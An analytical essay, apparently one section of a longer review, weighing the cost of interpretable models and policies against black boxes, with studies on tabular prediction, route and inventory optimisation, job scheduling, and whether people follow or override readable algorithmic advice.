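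For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the model less capable. Larger networks improved both capability and interpretability, so an organisation can make a model simpler by using more computation instead of accepting lower quality. These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model with the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is very small for a language model. Being able to follow a small circuit for one skill is also far from being able to follow the whole model.

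### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Most of the dispute concerns data in tables, such as loan applications and patient records. Rudin writes that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems of this kind "because they can't". Recent studies partly support this claim.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) is evidence against the idea that at least one near-optimal solution is likely to be simple. Black boxes reached an AUC of 0.917 in the study, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model, so the additive model closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. The black-box figure is an average over four types of model, and picking the best type for each dataset could presumably raise it.

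However, the additive model in that study had no *interactions*, so it could not represent, for example, that a high income matters less for an applicant with large debts. The study attributes the remaining gap to interactions. An additive model can include a few interactions between pairs of inputs and still be readable as a set of curves and small charts. The gap of 0.017 therefore reflects one rather strict form of interpretability. The study mainly tested explanation methods and did not search for the best interpretable model on each dataset.

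Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They say a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which concentrated on additive models, provides strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Their own benchmark includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure the gap between those and interpretable models, but it shows how much results depend on which interpretable method an analyst tries.

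In classification, the task in most of Rudin's examples, most methods performed similarly. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model that can include interactions, did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a very basic method, did worse. When the task was to predict a number, the differences were large and consistent, with explainable boosting machines first and plain linear models near the bottom. An analyst who tried only a linear model would often have seen a conflict between accuracy and simplicity that a better interpretable model would have reduced. This fits Rudin's explanation of Breiman's mistake.

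Another result fits that explanation less well. Rudin sees a very large difference between CART trees and trees from modern exact methods. On the datasets they tested, Billa and colleagues found that the two predicted about equally well, with a slight advantage for the CART trees. The modern trees were much smaller but took roughly 100 times as long to build.

The black boxes in the September 2026 study were older designs: random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks trained on a huge number of artificial tables before they are applied to the user's data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that its model beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The gap between black boxes and interpretable models has therefore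 probably widened on small tables. That would matter for the argument, because simple models could compete on small, noisy tables when complex models overfit, and a network with so much prior training may overfit less. Neither of the two 2026 studies includes such a model, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

### Solutions that resemble familiar ones

Under Rudin's distinction, an optimisation problem with known data has no noise, because the data determine each solution's objective value exactly. If the problem has many near-optimal solutions, they come from its structure. On a street grid, for example, a driver can often turn one block earlier and lose only a few seconds.

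Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, use this freedom to find solutions that are easier to justify. They point out that for a few problems, the optimal solution is already easy to justify. If a manager has to pick the two cheapest of five projects, the second-lowest cost fully explains the choice, because every chosen project costs at most that much and every rejected one at least that much. For most problems, though, a proof that a solution is optimal is as hard to understand as the solution.

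They therefore treat explainability as a second objective next to cost. A solution counts as explainable if it resembles what people did in similar situations before. The planner needs a record of past instances with their solutions, and a list of features that people understand. For a new instance, the method selects the past instances that are similar enough and looks for a solution x that keeps both its cost and the following sum low:

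Σᵢ λᵢ · dᵢ(x) / (1 + β · eᵢ).

Here dᵢ(x) is the difference in features between x and the solution used in past instance i, and eᵢ is the difference between that instance and the new one. A larger β gives less similar instances less influence. λᵢ is people's rating of the old solution, between −1 and 1. A negative rating pushes the new solution away from the old one, so the method can avoid repeating past mistakes.

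The planner traces the compromises between the two objectives by minimising α times the cost plus (1 − α) times this sum for different values of α. Suppose a driver's usual route is the only precedent, λ = 1, the two instances do not differ, and three routes are worth considering today.

| Route | Minutes today | Important streets on which it differs from the usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 30 | 6 |
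| Compromise | 30.5 | 2 |
| Usual | 34 | 0 |

The choice of α determines how many minutes each difference counts as. Below 0.125 minutes, the method recommends the fastest route, and above 1.75 minutes it recommends the usual one. In between, it recommends the compromise, which removes four of the six differences and takes 1.7 per cent longer than the fastest route. Removing all six takes 13 per cent longer.

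This kind of feature is also easy to compute with. For each important street, such as a bridge, the method only records whether a route uses it. It then lowers the costs of important streets on the old route, raises the costs of the other important streets, and runs the ordinary solver. Aigner and colleagues proved that the problem stays easy as long as the original one is easy for any costs, including the negative ones that the reductions can create. Other features make the problem hard. For example, packing a suitcase to weigh exactly as much as last year's is NP-hard, even if nothing else about the contents matters.

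They tested the method on shortest-path problems, using both artificial and real road networks, and traced the curve of best compromises between travel cost and resemblance. They report that requiring an explainable path raised travel cost only slightly. Road networks are a favourable case because they usually offer many routes of similar length. The tests also measured only how closely a route resembles its precedents, assuming that the features are comprehensible, and not whether drivers find the resemblance convincing.

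With such a precedent, the dispatcher can say "we did nearly the same on the last rainy Monday", which makes the route explainable but not interpretable. Unlike a justification after the fact, this involves a sacrifice, because the solver gives up the route it would otherwise have chosen for one with a precedent.

### Why a flat optimum makes the price small

An optimum is *flat* if many different solutions are only slightly worse than the best one. If the fastest route takes 30 minutes and the planner accepts anything within 2 per cent, every route of up to 30.6 minutes is a candidate. Choosing the most familiar or the simplest of them adds at most 36 seconds, however the planner defines simplicity.

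Requiring a simple route still cannot improve solution quality, because that route was already available to the solver. At best, the simple route ties for the optimum, as in the mazes of Mansour and colleagues.

The additive model's narrow lead on the credit data does not contradict this, because analysts have to estimate how good a prediction model is, whereas the planner here knows every cost.

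Having many near-optimal solutions does not guarantee that one of them is simple. Suppose a driver wants a route with only one bridge, but every fast route crosses three. There may be thousands of routes within 2 per cent of the optimum that differ only in side streets, and all of them cross three bridges. This example fails a version of the first condition of the theorem by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, which is that the simple solutions must lie near the good ones.

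A simple rule for many instances is less likely to be near-optimal than a simple solution to one instance, because the solution in each leaf of a decision tree has to be near-optimal in every scenario that reaches it. For example, the good routes may all follow the lake one morning and all run inland the next. Even if each morning's optimum is flat, no single route is good on both, so a tree with few leaves can still have a large shortlist loss. Aigner and colleagues avoid this problem by solving each instance separately, so the small loss in quality they found for a familiar route is not evidence that a fixed rule would lose as little.

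## Simple policies for decisions made in sequence

Aigner and colleagues could solve every instance afresh because a solver can easily find a good route through a road network with known costs. The task is much harder when each decision changes the options for the next. The best policy must then account for everything that might happen later, and usually nobody can calculate it. A black-box policy is therefore only an approximation too, so a simple policy can beat it, though a simple policy can never beat the true optimum.

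### Why the best policy is often out of reach

Suppose a factory manager is selling a used machine and gets one offer a day for three days. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and expires if the manager turns it down. The manager can find the best policy by working backwards. On the third day, the manager must take the last offer, which averages 50, so on the second day the manager should accept anything above 50. The average price over the last two days is then 62.5, so on the first day the manager should accept only offers above 62.5. The average price under this policy is 69.5.

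Working backwards requires calculating the value of waiting in every possible state, which is feasible here because a state is just a day and an offer. A financial option may depend on the prices of eight stocks. With 50 possible prices for each stock, there are 39 trillion combinations on each date. Analysts therefore estimate the value of waiting from simulated or past data, and stop when today's payoff exceeds the estimate.

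Such estimates can be wrong. Suppose the factory's software estimates the value of waiting on the first day as 80 instead of 62.5, but is right about the second day. The factory then turns down some good offers and gets 68.0 on average, which is 1.5 below the optimum. A manager who uses one threshold for both days, taking the first offer above 58 or else whatever comes on the last day, averages 69.2, which is 0.3 below the optimum.

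### Decision trees for when to stop

Selling the machine is an *optimal stopping* problem, in which the only decision each day is whether to stop and collect a reward or continue. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) write the policy as a decision tree with "stop" or "go" at each leaf. They search for the tree that earns the highest average reward on a sample of past or simulated histories, without estimating the value of waiting.

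Ciocan and Mišić proved that a deep enough tree can come as close as desired to the optimal policy, but also that even simplified versions of the search are NP-hard. With route trees, fixing the questions made it possible to find the best solution for each leaf separately. In a stopping problem, the leaves depend on one another, because whether to stop in one leaf depends on the rewards available later in the others. They therefore use a greedy method, which starts with a single leaf and keeps splitting leaves until another split no longer improves the reward enough.

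Ciocan and Mišić tested their tree policies on options that the holder can exercise on any of several dates, using both simulated prices and real S&P 500 data. The trees earned more than two standard methods, one that estimates the value of waiting by regression and one that derives a policy from an upper limit on the reward. Neither method is a neural network, so the result does not show how trees compare with deep learning. On a separate problem simple enough to solve exactly, the trees were optimal or very close to it. Ciocan and Mišić had expected readable policies to do worse in general than the best approximations, and they present these as cases where interpretability sacrifices little performance.

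Another option is to keep estimating values but make the estimates readable. In *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate the long-run value of each action as a weighted sum of features. They limit estimation error by automatically choosing how strongly to restrain the weights. They report that their method matched or beat the alternatives on data from the Chinese platforms Kuaishou and Taobao, but they expect linear formulas to lose quality where the true relationships are strongly nonlinear.

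### Copying a black box or optimising directly

An organisation that wants a simple policy can optimise it directly for the goal, as Ciocan and Mišić do, or train a black box first and fit a simple model to its decisions. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) takes the second approach, training a readable scheduler on decisions made by a neural one. Copying turns a hard planning problem into ordinary prediction, but the copy can repeat the black box's mistakes.

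Suppose the factory wants one threshold for the first two days and chooses the one that matches its faulty software's decisions most often. The software accepts offers above 80 on the first day and above 50 on the second. A threshold of 50 would give a different decision in 30 out of 100 sales, all on the first day. A threshold of 80 would give a different decision on 30 per cent of second-day offers, but only 80 out of 100 sales reach the second day, so the decisions would differ in 24. No other threshold does better, so the factory adopts 80 for both days.

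| Policy | Threshold on day 1 | Threshold on day 2 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 62.5 | 50 | 69.5 |
| Faulty software | 80 | 50 | 68.0 |
| One threshold, optimised directly | 58 | 58 | 69.2 |
| One threshold, copied from the optimal policy | 62.5 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| One threshold, copied from the faulty software | 80 | 80 | 64.4 |

Copying has spread the software's mistake to the second day, when the software was right. The copy of the optimal policy also does slightly worse than the directly optimised threshold, because copying counts every mistake equally, as does the training of an ordinary classification tree.

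Zhang (2025) compared the two approaches on real data in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, although for a decision that a company makes once per customer, not in sequence. A retailer had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. Zhang looked for the most profitable one-sentence rule for sending coupons, using a few conditions joined by "and", "or" or "either but not both".

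The subset argument also supports direct optimisation, because a copied rule is one of the permitted rules and so cannot earn more than the best of them. This is guaranteed only for an exact search and for the customers in the training data. Zhang searched greedily for the three-condition rules and judged them on new customers, so the guarantee does not apply there. The paper's formal theorem covers only how quickly a copied rule approaches the best possible copy as the data grow.

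| Policy | Profit per customer on held-back data |
|---|---|
| Neural network | $3.03 |
| Three conditions, optimised directly | $2.80 |
| Causal forest, which averages many trees | $2.78 |
| Sparse linear formula | $2.70 |
| Three conditions, copied from a neural network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The directly optimised sentence earns 23 cents less than the best black box, a price of interpretability of about 7.5 per cent. It does about as well as the causal forest, a black box that many analysts would have used. Zhang suggests that customers responded to the coupon in much the same way, so a complex model could add little.

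Copying loses another 21 cents, but some of that loss may come from having less data. The network that Zhang copied had learned from 40 per cent of the customers, while the direct search used 80 per cent. Copying the network that earned $3.03 would have better measured the loss from copying itself, though it would have left no fresh training data for fitting the copy.

The winning policy sends a coupon to customers who bought many items at Christmas over the last two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during last year's holiday promotion. Zhang limited these one-sentence policies to about five conditions, based on earlier research on explanations, but did not test whether customers or sales staff understand them.

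### Copies of neural policies for games and robots

Copying a policy is riskier when decisions are made in sequence, because one mistake can lead to a state that the original policy never visited, where its recorded decisions offer no guidance. A common remedy, DAgger, runs the copy, records what the original would have done in each state the copy reaches, and retrains the copy on those decisions.

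In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied neural policies into about 40,000 linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks. The original policies had been trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means trial and error with a reward for good results. Copies trained with DAgger were better than copies trained only on recordings of the original.

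On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the copies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. There were exceptions. For example, some fairly simple policies solved Pong, while the more complex copies did not. No copy solved Seaquest, in which 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 for Pong.

All the simple policies were copies, so their failure on Seaquest could mean either that the game needs a complex policy or that copying missed a good simple one. Kohler and colleagues also made only about 400 copies across all four Atari games, compared with 35,000 for the control tasks. Searching directly for a simple Seaquest policy would help separate the two explanations, but it might well be harder than copying.

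Kohler and colleagues measured readability without asking people. They wrote each policy out as a plain sequence of calculations, then recorded how long a computer took to make one decision and how much space the program needed. The two measures can rank policies differently. A large tree is quick to use because each decision follows only one branch, but a small neural network can be shorter to write out. Kohler and colleagues criticise Mansour and colleagues for assuming that the trees in their maze result are interpretable. Measuring readability this way is more systematic, but it is still a substitute for testing with people.

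### Simple structure as a guide to the search

A simple rule can also help without replacing the black box. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, use the form of an order-up-to rule to train neural networks that restock warehouses for the online retailer Alibaba. An ordinary network calculates the order directly. In DeepStock, the network calculates a target, and the order is

max(target − stock on hand and on order, 0).

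The policy's form prevents some obvious mistakes early in training. A poorly trained network that always orders 50 units will keep accumulating stock, while one that always sets a stock target of 50 will stop ordering once stock reaches 50.

This form does not restrict the possible policies, because the network can set a different target for every state and so produce any order it could have produced before. The best policy is therefore unchanged, and any improvement must come from an easier search. DeepStock can combine this form with a second technique, in which the network sets weights for a few familiar figures, such as recent and forecast demand.

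Xie and colleagues trained the order-up-to form with three methods. In one experiment with artificial demand, the cost on new data exceeded the optimum by the following percentages.

| Training method | Free network | Order-up-to form |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| PPO | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Differentiable simulator | 44.6% | 26.4% |

DDPG and PPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning. The differentiable simulator instead calculates how each change to the network affects the total simulated cost. The same procedure tuned all three methods by trying 50 combinations of settings, such as how strongly each training step changes the network. The form also reduced the number of combinations needed to beat the simulator method, from 17 to 11 for DDPG and from 32 to 7 for PPO.

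This experiment favours the order-up-to form. Its customers wait for deliveries and demand on different days is independent, so the best policy has that form. At Alibaba, customers do not wait, so a plain order-up-to rule is not optimal, but the network can compensate by adjusting its target to the outstanding orders.

On Alibaba's data, the researchers trained on 50,000 products and tested on 5,000 from a later period. Each trial took about 24 hours, so they allowed only ten per method. With DDPG, the free network's share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher than that of the network with both devices, and it kept goods about six days longer. More tuning might have narrowed this gap. The best alternative to DeepStock, the simulator method with the order-up-to form, had a share of days out of stock 2.2 percentage points higher but kept goods for 2.8 days less. Alibaba treated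 one percentage point of days out of stock as equivalent to keeping goods about two days longer, so DeepStock's overall lead was equivalent to only about a day and a half of keeping goods.

In April 2025, Alibaba moved most of its products to the new policy and compared the results with a simulation of what its previous systems would have done that month. Under the new policy, imported goods spent about one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, with no noticeable change in how often they ran out.

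*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DeepStock as a policy with a form "that operators can read", which is true only of the last step, where anyone can subtract the stock from the target. The target itself comes from a neural network, and staff cannot work out why it is 80 rather than 60 or 100. DeepStock is therefore a better-trained black box with a readable output, not an interpretable surrogate. Xie and colleagues call its decisions interpretable but did not test this with the people who manage the stock.

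### Evolved trees for a supply chain

Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, looked for decision trees that could replace black boxes altogether. Their method maintains a population of trees, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps the better ones. Reinforcement learning sets the action in each leaf. They also tested genetic programming, an older way of evolving trees. Every learning or search method could run the simulation 5,000 times, and most used default settings. The trees were therefore not tuned more carefully than the black boxes, although the defaults may have suited some methods better than others.

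In the first problem, a fictional company decides which of 100 orders to outsource. On three sets of orders, the new trees earned about as much as a neural policy, with no statistically significant difference. They earned 1 to 3 per cent less than a search that decided on each order individually, but that search produces only a list of decisions for those 100 orders, while a tree also applies to new ones. Under one very short tree, the company would outsource any order that needed more than four units of component A.

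The second problem was scheduling the production of laser-cutting machines at an Italian manufacturer. The table shows the average time needed to finish all orders (lower is better) for one of the four artificial sets and for 345 real orders from the company.

| Method | Artificial orders | Company's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 452.6 | 2,055 |
| Neural policy | 451.7 | 1,873 |
| New evolved trees | 454.8 | 1,737 |
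| Trees from genetic programming | 451.7 | 1,565 |
| Earliest due date first | 462.0 | 1,510 |

On the company's orders, the new trees finished 7 per cent sooner than the neural policy, and the trees from genetic programming finished 16 per cent sooner. Both kinds of tree did worse than the rule of starting with the order due first, which needs no training. On three of the four artificial sets, the new trees were worse than random search by less than 1 per cent.

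Genetti and colleagues conclude that interpretable trees perform as well as black boxes and sometimes better. Their tables support this more for genetic programming than for their own method. The result on the company's orders also reflects how well the neural policy was trained as much as how good the trees are, since a well-trained policy should at least match a due-date rule that a foreman could apply by hand. The researchers suspect that the other methods might match that rule with more simulation runs.

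### Scheduling programs

In *job shop scheduling*, each job must visit several machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple priority rules, such as "take the shortest task first". In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for a short program that switches between five such rules as conditions change. The search alters the program's structure step by step and adjusts its numbers after each change.

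The table shows how much longer the schedules took, on average, than the best known ones, for the smallest and largest groups in a standard collection of test problems.

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single priority rule for each problem | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Neural network that switches between the rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Program | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| CP-SAT, a general solver, with one hour | 0.02% | 3.9% |

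The program clearly beats a neural network that chooses among the same rules. Both trained for 10,000 simulated schedules per problem, but the network was small and its settings were fixed, with no sign of tuning for this task. On the largest problems, the program also beats the general solver, which cannot find the best schedule within an hour. A readable policy can outperform an unrestricted search that runs out of time, as the subset argument allows.

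Hu and colleagues also list published results for stronger neural methods, which build or improve whole schedules. The best of these beat the program in 13 of 16 groups of problems, often by less than one percentage point. The program did better in the other three, including the largest. The neural methods typically need more computing power, but several are trained once and then handle new problems, whereas Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem. A factory that followed their procedure would get a new program for every batch of jobs, and its staff would have to learn a new rule each time.

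The programs are also less readable than the word suggests. One of them starts by checking whether

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0,

where the letters stand for figures such as the share of machines that are free. If so, it gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If not, it calculates a second weighted sum to choose between two other rules. A worker can follow these steps but would need a computer to keep the five figures up to date. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to explain the program in words, and leave studies with people to future work.

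### A readable rule for data centres

Google uses a much shorter formula to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the formula, along with a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test keeps the best versions. The formula is meant to avoid stranded capacity, which arises when a computer runs out of memory while much of its processor is idle, or the reverse.

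If a job would take up a share p of a computer's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the computer's score is

−(p + m + p/m + m/p),

and the job goes to the computer with the highest score. A computer on which the job needs half of both resources scores −3. One on which it needs 20 per cent of the free processor capacity and 80 per cent of the free memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave plenty of processor capacity but little memory to go with it. The formula therefore favours computers with room to spare and a balance of resources that suits the job.

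According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. They preferred it to a policy from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the neural policy, so it is unclear how much worse it performed or how much tuning it received. But the claim that the rule is readable is easy to check, since an engineer can work out with a pocket calculator which of two computers will get a job.

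## What people do with a solution they understand

Google's computers apply the scheduling formula exactly as written, but people often depart from a plan. When they do, the last of the four premises, that people carry out both solutions as written, is false. A simple rule can then beat an unrestricted one even if the solver has complete information and searches perfectly.

Suppose a solver's plan is worth 100 to a factory when the staff follow it, and their old routine is worth 70. If they follow the plan 60 per cent of the time and otherwise use the old routine, the factory gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 on average. A readable rule worth 95 gives 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 if the staff follow it 90 per cent of the time. Following the plan adds 30 to the value of the old routine and following the rule adds 25, so the rule gives the higher average if the staff follow it more than 0.6 × 30/25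 = 72 per cent of the time.

The rule can do better than the plan only if staff ignore the plan fairly often. If they follow the plan more than 83 per cent of the time, the factory gets more than 95, which is more than it would get from the rule even if staff always followed it.

### Following only part of the advice

The factory's result is a simple average because one day's choice does not affect the next. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies decisions that do affect later ones, where mixing two policies can be worse than following either one alone. In its model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the *adherence level*, and otherwise does what they did before.

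One of their examples could describe a doctor and a new treatment. The algorithm recommends starting the treatment and then continuing it in a particular way. The doctor's usual next step is harmful after the new treatment, which never mattered before because the doctor never started that treatment. The results below assume that usual care is worth 50.

| Share of recommendations followed | Value |
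|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 50% | 27.5 |
| 90% | 45.5 |
| All | 55 |

The advice beats usual care only if the doctor follows more than 95 per cent of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, the result can be worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the problem. A mixture of the advice and current practice can also beat both, provided neither is optimal.

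They propose searching for the recommendation that works best at the expected adherence level. The result is never worse than current practice, because current practice is always one of the options. A solver that accounts for partial adherence this way might reduce the readable rule's advantage without becoming more readable itself.

Their basic model assumes a fixed adherence level, whatever the algorithm recommends. They reject the assumption in earlier work on simple and interpretable policies that people would follow such policies perfectly. The 90 per cent in the factory example is also an assumption until someone measures it.

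### What overrides cost and what they add

People override optimised plans, often with worse results. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. But their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, perhaps because the tool had little past data on those products and the merchants knew more about them.

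Judges who decide on bail show a similar split. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 per cent of them do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and most of their overrides are no better than random. The other 10 per cent do better than the algorithm.

Workers in Alibaba's warehouses sometimes ignore the box size that an algorithm recommends. They may see that a smaller box will do, because the algorithm does not account for goods that fold or compress, or they may take a larger box to save effort. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that changing the recommendation for orders that workers would probably have overridden reduced overrides by 19 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. Workers followed the advice more because it suited them better, and nobody had to explain the algorithm to them.

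Removing human discretion can also make results worse. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, presumably because managers had information about the cases and the analysts that it lacked. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers had an algorithm's support but made the decisions themselves. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent.

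Adherence is therefore a poor goal in itself. Suppose the factory's staff abandon the plan on the 40 per cent of days when it would have been worth only 50. If the plan is worth 100 on average, it must be worth about 133 on the other days. The factory averages 108 with these overrides, and a readable rule that persuaded the staff to follow the plan every day would reduce that to 100.

### Whether people understand small models

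A readable rule is useful for its readability only if people understand it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, asked inexperienced users to answer questions using a table, a tree or a list of rules. The users were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables. This result favours the trees of Goerigk and Hartisch, which can be printed as tables, like the one for the five projects. A tree with different questions on each branch does not fit into a simple grid.

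*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better use of a model they understand. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All versions predicted the same price for each of the ten ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

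| Model | Average error in guessing its prediction | Average distance of own estimate from its prediction | Average error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

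The small visible model was clearly the easiest to predict. With eight features, people who could see the coefficients predicted the model's output less accurately than those who could not. A budget formula with eight inputs may therefore be too long for an untrained reader, although a manager who uses it every month would have more practice than these participants.

Understanding the small model did not make people follow it more closely. Following it would have helped them, because its predictions for the ordinary apartments were more accurate than their own estimates. They said they were more confident in it than people who saw the hidden model with eight features were in theirs, but their estimates did not reflect this, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Asking users whether they trust a rule is therefore a weak substitute for observing whether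 they follow it.

### Why clear models can hide mistakes

The same experiments tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. One apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients could have worked out why, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see them. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

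Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and the researchers no longer found harm from visible coefficients. In the fourth, a message saying the apartment was unusual removed the harm. An organisation could presumably copy either remedy easily, for instance by asking planners what they would do before showing them the rule's answer.

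The participants were members of the public with no stake in the apartments, and the price predictions they were making are easier to disregard than a delivery plan. But professionals make related mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused additive models and explanation tools.

### Whether understanding raises adherence

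Later experiments have not found a dependable gain from transparency either. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports that interpretability did not robustly increase trust, while telling people how the predictions turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people with a transparent model made slightly smaller errors, but transparency alone did not reliably make them use the model more.

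In a field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, the employees who decide how many products to send to each store were, contrary to expectation, more likely to second-guess an interpretable algorithm than a less interpretable one. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that performed about equally well, each of which provided the recommendations for half of the decisions. One was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and the other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*).

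Employees accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand than from the simple average. In interviews, they described inventing stories about why the average had gone wrong and then overruling it, which DeStefano and colleagues call *overconfident troubleshooting*. These overrides led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of readability on acceptance. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this also raised acceptance. Some employees may have considered a three-week average too crude, which would be a reasonable objection because the rule ignores Christmas. A cleaner test would present the same recommendations with and without the rule that produced them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

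### Matching the way people think

Being able to read a model may matter less than agreeing with it. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues argue in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006) that managers distrust good software when its model differs from their own idea of how customers behave. They see conflicting advice and rate the software lower because of the uncertainty.

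The experiment used a charity's list of 200,000 invented donors. Participants rated 20 donors as targets for a mailing, using each donor's age and the date, number and size of their past donations. Software predicted how much money a campaign based on these ratings would raise. Participants could revise their ratings over ten rounds, and they earned more if their final campaigns did better. One group saw only the predicted result. The second also learned how much the best possible ratings would raise, the third learned which factors they were weighting too much or too little, and the fourth learned both. To test how much they had learned, all participants then rated 20 new donors without the software.

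The published version, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, reports that either kind of feedback alone had little lasting effect. The two kinds together moved people's thinking towards the model, and people whose thinking had moved rated the software more highly. A company that introduces a readable rule might therefore benefit from letting staff practise with it and see what their own choices would have cost. But participants never saw the software's formula, so the experiment did not test readability itself, and people who rate software highly may not follow its advice.

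Another approach is to fit the rule to the way people already think. Goerigk and colleagues make this case for rules that prescribe features, citing route-choice studies by Manley and colleagues. Those studies found that travellers navigate by a few landmarks and that strictly optimal paths predict their actual routes poorly. A list of districts is probably closer to a driver's own plan than a list of 50 street segments.

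The same evidence casts doubt on the perfect user assumed in their tests, because a driver who steers by landmarks is unlikely to find the fastest streets between them. The studies also don't show that drivers would follow a prescribed list, since they describe what people do without advice, and districts are different from landmarks.

There is better evidence that people like to keep some control. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Dietvorst and colleagues made people less averse to an algorithm by letting them adjust its output. In the pricing game of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), both sellers chose the algorithm in 62 to 72 per cent of markets when it only recommended a price, but in about a quarter of markets after the first round of play when it set the price. Choosing to receive recommendations is a smaller commitment than following them, but the result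 suggests drivers might accept a list of districts more readily than a complete route.

### Experts who correct the model

A readable rule can also help before anyone has to follow it. Suppose a decision tree sends delivery vans over a certain bridge whenever the motorway is slow. A dispatcher who reads it may remember that the bridge has a weight limit that the programmer left out of the model. In a solver's output, the same mistake would appear only as one segment of some routes. Goerigk and colleagues claim that readable rules make such missing constraints immediately obvious to non-experts, but they have not tested this.

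Rudin describes a team that began work in 2007 on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, whose weights the team could discuss with the power company's engineers. The engineers' comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. Rudin writes that interpretability "had led to more overall accuracy".

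This is one researcher's recollection, without figures or a comparison team. It is compatible with the apartment experiments, because the engineers were experts who examined the whole model and had time to discuss it, whereas the participants in the experiments had to spot one bad prediction in a series.

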